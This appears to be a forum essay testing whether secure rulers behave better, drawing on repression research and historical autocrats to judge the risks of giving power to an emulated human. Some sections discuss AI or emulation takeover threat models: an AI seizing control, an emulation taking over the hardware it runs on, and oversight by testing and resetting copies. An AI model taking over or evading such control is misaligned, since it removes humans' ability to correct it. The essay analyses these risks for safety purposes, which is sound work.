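*State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport, 2007) reviews forty years of statistical research on repression, which includes arrests, torture, censorship and killing. The most stable finding in that research is that governments respond to challenges with repression, which Davenport calls the law of coercive responsiveness. In a later article, *The States Must Be Crazy*, Davenport and Cyanne Loyle write that dissent always increases repression, even though repression has no predictable effect on dissent.

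A very secure state can still repress people who pose little danger to it. Davenport and Loyle study the US government's campaign against the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist organisation of the late 1960s and early 1970s that had no realistic prospect of overthrowing the government. To refrain from repression, a ruler might therefore need to feel unthreatened by disagreement as well as safe from overthrow.

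Repression also tends to continue once it has started. *The Death and Life of State Repression*, a book on spells of repression between 1976 and 2006, describes it as slow to change unless something disturbs the ruling group. Democratisation did most to end it. Naming and shaming, sanctions and military intervention did not seem to help. Nothing can disturb a perfectly secure ruler, so if such a ruler began with a secret police, it might stay.

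Fear also leads rulers to make concessions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the danger comes from the population and concentrate power when it comes from insiders. İnönü similarly opened up Turkish politics in response to a foreign threat, when he was under pressure from Stalin and needed Western help. A ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to repress people, but also less reason to grant them anything. Which effect is larger depends on what the ruler wants, and the research on threats doesn't measure that.

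*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, used new data on how far each dictator had concentrated power and found that more concentration led to more repression. This is evidence against the idea that dictators become gentler when they are free from rivals in the party and army. Herd could reply that these dictators were still afraid, since the essay *How Tyrants Fall* says that two-thirds of personalist dictators lose power and end up jailed, exiled or dead.

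### Two ways for a ruler to be safe

Some rulers were safe because they lived under rules that protected anyone who lost power, while others became safe by destroying everyone who could threaten them.

The first kind of safety has a good record, but rulers who had it also faced limits on their power. In Eisner's data, the murder of kings became much rarer after the sixteenth century, and he thinks one reason was that laws increasingly settled who would inherit power. Today an elected president can expect a quiet retirement but also has to obey courts and leave on time. If such leaders behave better than dictators, the reason may be these limits rather than their safety.

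The person Herd describes would have the second kind. Svolik calls dictators like this "established autocrats", because their allies can no longer credibly threaten to remove them. He cites historians who say Stalin held this position after the purges of the late 1930s and Mao from 1958. How the two men behaved from then on is the closest thing to a direct test of whether security makes rulers behave better.

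Stalin's record partly supports Herd, since the mass shootings stopped in late 1938 and never returned on that scale. But in 1940 his police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners. In 1944 he deported the whole Chechen and Ingush population, around half a million people, and a large share of them died within a few years. Perhaps a million or more people starved in 1946 and 1947 while the state held grain in reserve and exported some. Although Stalin was safe from his colleagues, he had reason to fear Germany until 1945.

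Mao's record is worse for the theory. He launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 and the Cultural Revolution in 1966, both in the period when, on this account, he overrode other interests in the party. Herd could say that Mao still felt threatened, and after the famine Mao did suspect his colleagues of pushing him aside. But then a ruler's behavior depends on feeling safe, and a suspicious person can have overwhelming power without ever feeling safe. An honest AI could tell such a ruler that there was no plot, but this would help only if the ruler believed it.

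Franco's government killed tens of thousands of people in the years after the civil war, but by the 1960s it executed very few. He may have softened as he grew secure, but the decline may also mean only that the repression had worked, leaving his opponents dead, abroad or too frightened to act. In September 1975, two months before he died, his government shot five more people after a series of attacks on the police, which suggests it was still willing to kill when challenged.

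Louis XIV of France was secure at home when he banned Protestant worship in 1685. He had lived through a rebellion as a boy, but nobody seriously threatened his throne after he took personal charge in 1661. His soldiers had already been forcing Protestants to convert by living in their houses and abusing them. About 200,000 people fled abroad, and France lost soldiers and skilled workers as a result. In 1689 Vauban, his leading military engineer, wrote a memorandum setting out the damage and urging that the exiles be allowed to return, but Louis kept the ban. He had foreign rivals and may have wanted to impress other Catholic monarchs, but poverty and ignorance don't explain why he persisted.

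### Rulers who needed little from their people

Herd's ruler would not need anyone to work, fight or pay taxes. Autocrats with a lot of oil and few subjects come closest to this. Foreign companies pump the oil and pay the government directly, so the ruler can stay rich even if most of the population produces nothing.

| | Equatorial Guinea | Qatar | Brunei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Teodoro Obiang, since 1979 | Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, since 2013 | Hassanal Bolkiah, since 1967 |
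| How he came to power | Coup against his uncle | His father abdicated | His father abdicated |
| Life expectancy, roughly | Low sixties | 82 | 75 |
| What citizens get | Poor public services | Free health care and schooling, many state jobs | Free health care and schooling, no income tax |

Equatorial Guinea began producing oil on a large scale in the 1990s. National income peaked at roughly $20,000 per person, enough to pay for decent schools and clinics for everyone. Yet a 2006 household survey classed about three-quarters of the population as poor. Human Rights Watch's *Manna from Heaven?* (2017) reported that the government was spending only 2 to 3 per cent of its budget on health and a similar share on education. That year a French court convicted Obiang's son, the country's vice-president, of laundering embezzled public money. He had owned a mansion in Paris and a collection of Michael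 Jackson memorabilia.

Obiang could have helped his people while giving up little himself, but he mostly didn't. In terms of the inequality, C was small and w was apparently smaller. Herd might blame fear, since Obiang came to power by having his predecessor overthrown and shot, and mercenaries plotted to remove him in 2004. Fear could explain spending on guards, but not on the mansion.

Citizens of Qatar and Brunei have done far better. Their rulers inherited power, whereas Obiang fought for his, which fits the idea that selection matters. But Qatar's ruling family has had coups too, most recently in 1995, and generosity to a few hundred thousand citizens is a cheap way to keep them loyal, so treating them well doesn't prove goodwill.

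Roughly seven in eight of Qatar's residents are foreigners, and most of them are migrant workers with no political voice. Until a few years ago they generally needed an employer's permission to change jobs, and many needed it to leave the country. Employers often paid late or kept workers' passports, and builders worked in dangerous heat. In 2021 The Guardian counted more than 6,500 deaths since late 2010 among migrants from five South Asian countries. That figure covers every cause of death and a population of well over a million, so the death rate is not obviously high for a mostly young, male group. The government often recorded deaths as natural without finding out why healthy men had died, and this counts more against it than the number of deaths.

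Qatar could easily have afforded to treat its workers better. Paying two million of them another $100 a month would cost $2.4 billion a year, about 1 per cent of national income. The government eventually abolished most exit permits, let workers change jobs more freely and introduced a minimum wage of about $275 a month. It did so after unions complained to the International Labour Organization and while the 2022 World Cup was drawing international attention, so outside pressure probably mattered more than any new concern for the workers. Still, many migrants earned several times what they could have earned at home, and most rich democracies would not have let them in.

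Qatar needed these workers, so Herd could call this another case of exploitation for profit. Brunei's criminal law is harder to explain that way. The sultan has ruled under emergency powers throughout his reign and faces no organised opposition. In 2019 he brought into force a criminal code that allowed death by stoning for adultery and for sex between men. Nobody has been executed under it, and after an international outcry he promised not to use the death penalty. He may have wanted to strengthen his religious standing as the country's oil runs down. But he had little to gain materially, and the simplest explanation is that he thought the law was right. This is the danger cousin_it described, a secure ruler with firm beliefs about how other people should live.

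Statistics on hidden wealth suggest that Obiang's family is not unusual. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues (2017) found that when a country's oil income rose for reasons such as a higher world price, its residents' bank deposits in offshore centres that specialise in secrecy rose too, but only where checks on the government were weak. In oil-producing autocracies, about 15 per cent of the windfall seems to have ended up in secret accounts. Other kinds of income, which governments do not control directly, had little such effect.

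This is good evidence that unchecked rulers and their circles take money they don't need, though the data don't show who owned each account. Dictators might also keep a fortune abroad in case they have to flee, which a ruler who could never lose power would have no reason to do. The study can't distinguish that motive from greed.

### Which premises hold

Fear and rivalry have made many rulers behave worse, and bad information has made their mistakes deadlier. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper on how dictatorships decay, argues that repression and bad decisions feed each other, so removing one would help with the other. A safe and well-informed ruler would probably have fewer people killed out of panic or ignorance.

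Cruelty has causes besides fear, rivalry, scarcity and ignorance, and they are not necessarily minor. Obiang had more money than he could spend, Louis XIV had an honest adviser, and the Sultan of Brunei has had decades of security, yet each harmed or neglected people he could easily have treated better. The premise that those four causes explain nearly all past cruelty therefore fails. The premise that most people wish others slightly more good than ill may well be true, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a ruler can be fond of people in general while feeling nothing for foreigners or hating one religion.

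No historical case can test the claim that total security would gradually improve a person's character, because no ruler has been free of death, rivals and scarcity all at once, or had an adviser that was both wiser than any human and impossible to frighten. Long reigns are a poor test, since rulers grow old and sick during them. We also cannot learn from history how often a ruler with such an adviser would order it to stop criticising. Rulers have often silenced human critics even when listening would have helped them stay in power, and a ruler who could not lose power would have less need to listen.

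## What carries over to an emulated person

Besides having total security, an empowered emulation would have gained power differently from past rulers, which affects how far their record applies to it.

### How selection distorts the record

Suppose that 800 people in a town of 1,000 would use great power well and 200 would use it badly. The 200 fight harder for power, so one in ten of them gets it, compared with one in a hundred of the others. The town gets 8 good rulers and 20 bad ones, so about 29 per cent of its rulers are good, although 80 per cent of its people would have been.

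In general, if a share p of people would use power well and the rest are k times likelier to gain it, the share of rulers who are good is

p / (p + (1 − p)k).

| People who would rule well (p) | Good rulers if k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 66% | 39% |
| 80% | 80% | 57% | 29% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 9% | 3% |

We can also use the same formula to work back from rulers to people in general. If historians agreed that one ruler in ten had been good, the share of people who would rule well would be one in ten if k were 1, just over half if k were 10, and about three-quarters if k were 30. So a bad record among rulers could mean that hardly anyone is trustworthy or that most people are, depending on k.

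Here p is the share of people who would still behave well after power affected them. If power corrupts nearly everyone, p is low no matter how decent people were before they had it, and careful selection can't help much.

Nobody has measured k. Althaus and Baumann (2020) suggest in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic people may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders, perhaps because such people crave power and fame. They also warn that historians may look harder for these traits in leaders who did great harm.

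Althaus and Baumann say that under hereditary monarchy, or if a country filled its offices by lot, the people in power would be just as likely to be malevolent as everyone else. That is a little too strong for kings, but k should be much closer to 1 for them than for dictators, so hereditary rulers are the better comparison for a chosen person. They are a mixed group, including Joseph II but also Commodus and Leopold II.

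### Who would do the choosing

A project could push k below 1 by choosing its candidate well. Suppose a test passes nine in ten trustworthy people and three in ten of the others. Then k is one third, and if p is 80 per cent, 92 per cent of those who pass would rule well. But if untrustworthy people are ten times as likely as trustworthy people to volunteer for the test, the figure falls to 55 per cent. If they also learn to pass as often as trustworthy people, it falls back to 29 per cent.

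Althaus and Baumann think screening the first people emulated would be crucial, but doubt that existing tests are good enough. A clever candidate can lie in an interview or on a questionnaire. The most dangerous people have enough self-control to stay out of prison and no reason to see a therapist, so psychologists seldom study them. Former colleagues may know more, but a charming candidate could have fooled them too. Brain scans might be harder to fake, but using them for screening would require much better neuroscience.

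Who chooses the person to emulate may matter more than how candidates are tested. If the head of the company or government that builds the emulation can choose themselves, then k is the same as in the contest that put them in charge, and dictators are again the right comparison. Letting that leader pick a loyal friend is not much safer. Drawing candidates by lot before testing them would keep out self-promoters. Giving several unconnected groups a veto, and running the process openly and without haste, would make it harder for an insider to fix the result.

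Even a fair offer of power could attract the wrong people. If half of the trustworthy candidates refused because they thought nobody should have so much power, and all the other candidates accepted, k would be 2. In the comments on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Herd accepts that good people might decline to take over, but he expects their AI advisers to persuade them by explaining how much worse things could go otherwise. Advisers that could do that could presumably also talk them out of other scruples.

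If an emulated person is chosen by people who are neither candidates nor allies of candidates, the record of dictators is too pessimistic a guide to how that person would use power.

### Whether a copied human is safe for other humans

People disagree about p as well as k. Human values don't guarantee that a copied person would be safe, though some supporters of emulation assume they do. Stalin had human desires too, and having them doesn't make anyone want what is best for other people. Someone who wanted only what was best for everybody would be closer to a saint than to an ordinary decent person. Most of us put ourselves and our families first, which is why we need locks and police.

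Critics conclude that emulation is no substitute for trustworthy AI. If emulations could improve their own intelligence, the cleverest could dominate the rest, and only an even cleverer AI that was already trustworthy could police them. Critics also doubt that a simulated palace and servants would satisfy a dictator, because dictators want real people to obey and admire them.

The more careful case for emulation starts from the narrower claim that someone who woke up as a faster copy of herself would probably still care about the original and about the same family and friends. Some supporters add that only an emulation could fully share a person's values, because those values are about as complicated as the mind that holds them. Both claims are plausible, but they concern loyalty to one person, and everyone else would still depend on how much that person cared about them.

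For that reason, one version of the proposal has no single ruler. It would start by emulating a carefully chosen group of more than ten people, and perhaps eventually everyone, so that the decent majority could restrain the rest, as people do now. Objectors reply that someone could run copies of people on a private computer and do anything to them unseen. Those copies could not rebel, so a government would have little reason to protect them. A group chosen for skill at philosophy would also have a far higher share of atheists than the world does, and many people would not accept it as representing them.

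The copy also might not remain human. Engineers might fill gaps in a brain scan with machine learning, training the missing parts to reproduce the person's behaviour. The result might match the person for a while and then diverge, because it learned from experience in ways no human does. In that case, neither the person's past nor the history of rulers would be much of a guide to what it would do.

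### People who seize power

Somebody might also seize control of an emulation project. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what kind of person would do this. He compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself, and leans towards thinking the person would be worse.

Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers can reward an AI for being kind and honest and can monitor it much more closely than society monitors people. Someone who would seize control of the world is also likely to be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and might hurt others out of sadism or revenge. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to have those motives.

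However, an AI that has taken over is not a typical AI either. Suppose we score how good someone's values are, and humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3 because we know less about how they will turn out. If only those scoring below −1 take over, the humans who do so average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.8. In this example, the AIs that take over are worse than the humans who do, even though AIs are better on average.

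Davidson thinks this kind of model is too hard on AI. He argues that whether an AI takes over depends mainly on its willingness to cooperate and accept control, and developers might fail to instil that willingness while still giving the AI fairly good goals. But he accepts that future training may reward AIs mostly for completing tasks, which would make them less kind, and that a human ruler who already had everything would have fewer reasons to mistreat people.

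On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed mostly about how hard it is to give an AI good values. Davidson may well be right if it is easy, but if it is hard, an AI that took over would probably have goals that left no room for humans, and several readers expected extinction. One reader thought the essay's own arguments favoured a human takeover on balance. Another pointed out that anyone able and willing to steal AI from a large company would probably be worse than the people who already controlled it.

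Some readers thought the world could recover more easily from a human takeover, since a human can die or have a change of heart. That advantage would be smaller with an empowered emulation, which would have the human motives that worry Davidson but not a human lifespan. Choosing someone who had never sought power would answer his argument about the kind of person who seizes it, but not his argument about evolution, which applies to everyone.

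### Ruling without helpers, heirs or neighbours

Past rulers depended on people who could refuse to help them, as Joseph II found in Hungary. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) explains how emulation could remove this limit. Engineers could save one loyal emulation and copy it billions of times to staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy. A fresh copy would replace each one after a short period of work, so their loyalties would not have time to drift. There might even be one such official for each of the other residents.

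Shulman points out that these officials could enforce a liberal constitution as easily as a permanent tyranny. But they would remove a protection that people had under past rulers, since some of what looks like a ruler's restraint was other people's unwillingness to go further. One of Davidson's readers also suspects that Hitler protected his inner circle only because he needed it. The historical record therefore understates the danger of a ruler who has these officials.

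Helpers have also made some rulers' actions worse, as when Chinese officials competed to report enormous harvests. Copies of the ruler would have no careers to protect and might report bad news more honestly. But they would share the ruler's blind spots, so even a thousand of them might miss a mistake that one outsider would notice.

An emulation need not grow old or die. In a summary on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the worst regimes were short. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and life in China became much more normal after Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky, and concludes that the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) also lists ageing and death among the past sources of instability,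 and adds that emulation could preserve an entire human mind.

Suppose each ruler has a 29 per cent chance of being good and reigns for twenty years. Over a thousand years, fifty rulers would govern badly about 71 per cent of the time, but they would almost certainly include some good ones. A single ruler who lasted all thousand years would have a 71 per cent chance of governing badly throughout. The expected share of time under bad rule is the same in both cases, but nobody born under the bad thousand-year ruler would live to see a better one. The historical record therefore understates how long bad rule by an emulated person could last. It also understates how long good rule could last, since an ageless Marcus Aurelius would not have needed to leave Rome to Commodus.

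Other countries have also limited what rulers could do. Protestants could flee from Louis XIV, and foreign campaigners helped to end Leopold's rule in the Congo. Caplan argues that a totalitarian state falls behind its rivals if it keeps out foreign influence, but that its future leaders may lose faith in the system if it lets them see how other countries live. A ruler of the whole world would not face that dilemma, which is why Caplan considers movement towards world government the greatest political danger.

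Totalitarian states have typically fallen to war, resistance or a failed succession, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. An emulation in power might rule out all three. The one consolation is that a world with a single ruler would have no wars between states. One of Caplan's readers adds that a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for taking more power. The historical record therefore overstates both the risk of war under such a ruler and people's chances of escaping or outlasting one.

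### Speed and isolation

An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would experience twenty years of rule in about a week. Van Zanden thinks dictators' results get worse after eight to ten years. If that happens because holding power gradually changes them, the emulation would reach the same point within four days. If it happens because they age or make enemies, speed would make little difference.

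Speed would give the ruler more time to think before acting, and more thought might have improved many disastrous decisions. But a ten-minute talk with a human adviser would take nearly a week of the emulation's own time, so it would be tempted to consult only its own copies. If human critics took a month to notice a problem, the emulation would have lived through another 83 years. Past rulers' subjects had longer to react, so here too the historical record is probably too optimistic a guide.

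The difference in speed would also isolate the emulation from other people. Even the worst tyrants have eaten with other people, fallen ill, and aged at the same rate as their friends. Some of Davidson's readers argued that nearly everything people want, once they are fed and safe, involves other people, so even a selfish ruler would want to keep humans around. Others replied that such a ruler might want people to cower, and that AI companions might be funnier and more attractive than any human.

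Isolation would also protect the emulation from courtiers and flatterers, who have made many rulers worse. But on balance, isolation should make us expect worse from an emulation than the historical record suggests, because a ruler who no longer needs anyone's company has one less reason to care what happens to other people.

### Copying and self-editing

Copying would let an emulation take risks that would frighten an ordinary ruler. Shulman imagines two nuclear powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. Such a war would terrify ordinary people, but a society of copies willing to die for one another might accept it, because they could replace the dead as soon as they had built new computers. Past rulers who gambled on war could not replace their dead so easily, so if we judge by the historical record,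 we may underestimate how often an emulation would take the risk.

If several groups of emulations competed, a group with even a small advantage could multiply and crowd out the rest. Shulman fears that this pressure would push them all into risky changes to their own minds, until they no longer cared about anything humans value. He thinks emulations might form a single world authority to prevent this. That would stop the competition, but it would also concentrate power, which is why the choice of person to emulate matters so much.

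An emulation could also edit itself. Engineers could imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes by altering its software. Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but some might improve it. An emulated ruler who felt guilty about a massacre could delete the guilt, while past rulers had to live with it or find an excuse.

The emulation could also strengthen its conscience, and a person who cares about others usually wants to go on caring. But well-meant changes can have side effects. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of leaving the person's values intact, the chance of their surviving a hundred edits would be only about 37 per cent. What the person's friends observed before the scan might then no longer be evidence of the emulation's character. No past ruler could change their own nature so quickly, so the historical record understates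 the risk of trusting an emulated person unless something prevents the emulation from editing itself.

### Who holds the reset switch

The strongest reason to think the historical record is too gloomy a guide to emulated people is that researchers could inspect them in ways nobody could inspect Leopold II before he acquired the Congo. Shulman suggests giving copies exhaustive psychological tests and putting them in staged situations while researchers watch the software directly. They could convince a copy that it had just gained absolute power, see what it did, and then repeat the test with a fresh copy that had no memory of the first.

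Giving a copy of the candidate pretend power for a day can't show how the candidate would act after a century of real power. An intelligent copy might also suspect that a sudden offer of power over the world was a trick. Researchers would also be deceiving and then deleting copies that may be people in every way that matters.

Researchers could undo a change for the worse by restoring an earlier version of the emulation. Shulman thinks that emulations could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values drifted. But resets like these would also undo any change for the better, so a project that relied on them regularly could not also count on Herd's idea that secure power gradually improves people.

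These tools protect everyone else only while someone other than the emulation can use them. Before the project hands over power, its staff can inspect and reset the emulation. They could also keep resetting it until it agreed with them, in which case they would be the real rulers and their characters would matter more than the emulation's. After the handover, an emulation with decisive power could take over the computers it ran on. It could then use the same tools on its subjects if they were emulations too, reading their thoughts and resetting anyone who disagreed.

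If other people kept reliable control of the hardware, the emulation would not be an unchecked ruler. It would be more like a leader whom a party or parliament can dismiss, so the better record of institutionalised autocracies and democracies would be more relevant.

### Why the worst cases matter most

Even among ordinary rulers, a few extreme cases cause most of the harm. Three men account for most of the deaths in Rummel's count, so a study of typical rulers would miss most of the killing. Herd, who is optimistic about secure rulers, also says in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that the risk lies "in the tails and not the average".

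Suppose a candidate has a 95 per cent chance of ruling well, scored as +1, and a 5 per cent chance of doing something terrible, scored as −x. Choosing this candidate has a positive expected value only if x is below 19. Making the good outcome 10 per cent better raises that limit to about 21, while halving the chance of the terrible outcome raises it to 39, so it would be worth giving up a good deal of talent in a candidate to reduce the chance of cruelty.

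The terrible outcome could be far worse than anything in history. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin ruling permanently as an emulated mind that never died, with obedient AI and nobody left to restrain any sadism. A permanently good ruler would also be enormously valuable, so scale alone does not make the bad outcome count for more. But if people turned the candidate down, they could still reach a good future in other ways, which a permanent tyranny would rule out.

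This reasoning applies to the alternatives too. If refusing to empower anyone meant a 20 per cent chance that a hostile AI killed everybody, a 5 per cent chance of a tyrant might be the better risk. Caplan distrusts such trade-offs. On Econlib (2008), he guesses that a totalitarian world government has a 5 per cent chance of arising in the next thousand years and lasting for a thousand or more. He warns that people who turn to world government for protection against other catastrophes may help bring about a totalitarian one.
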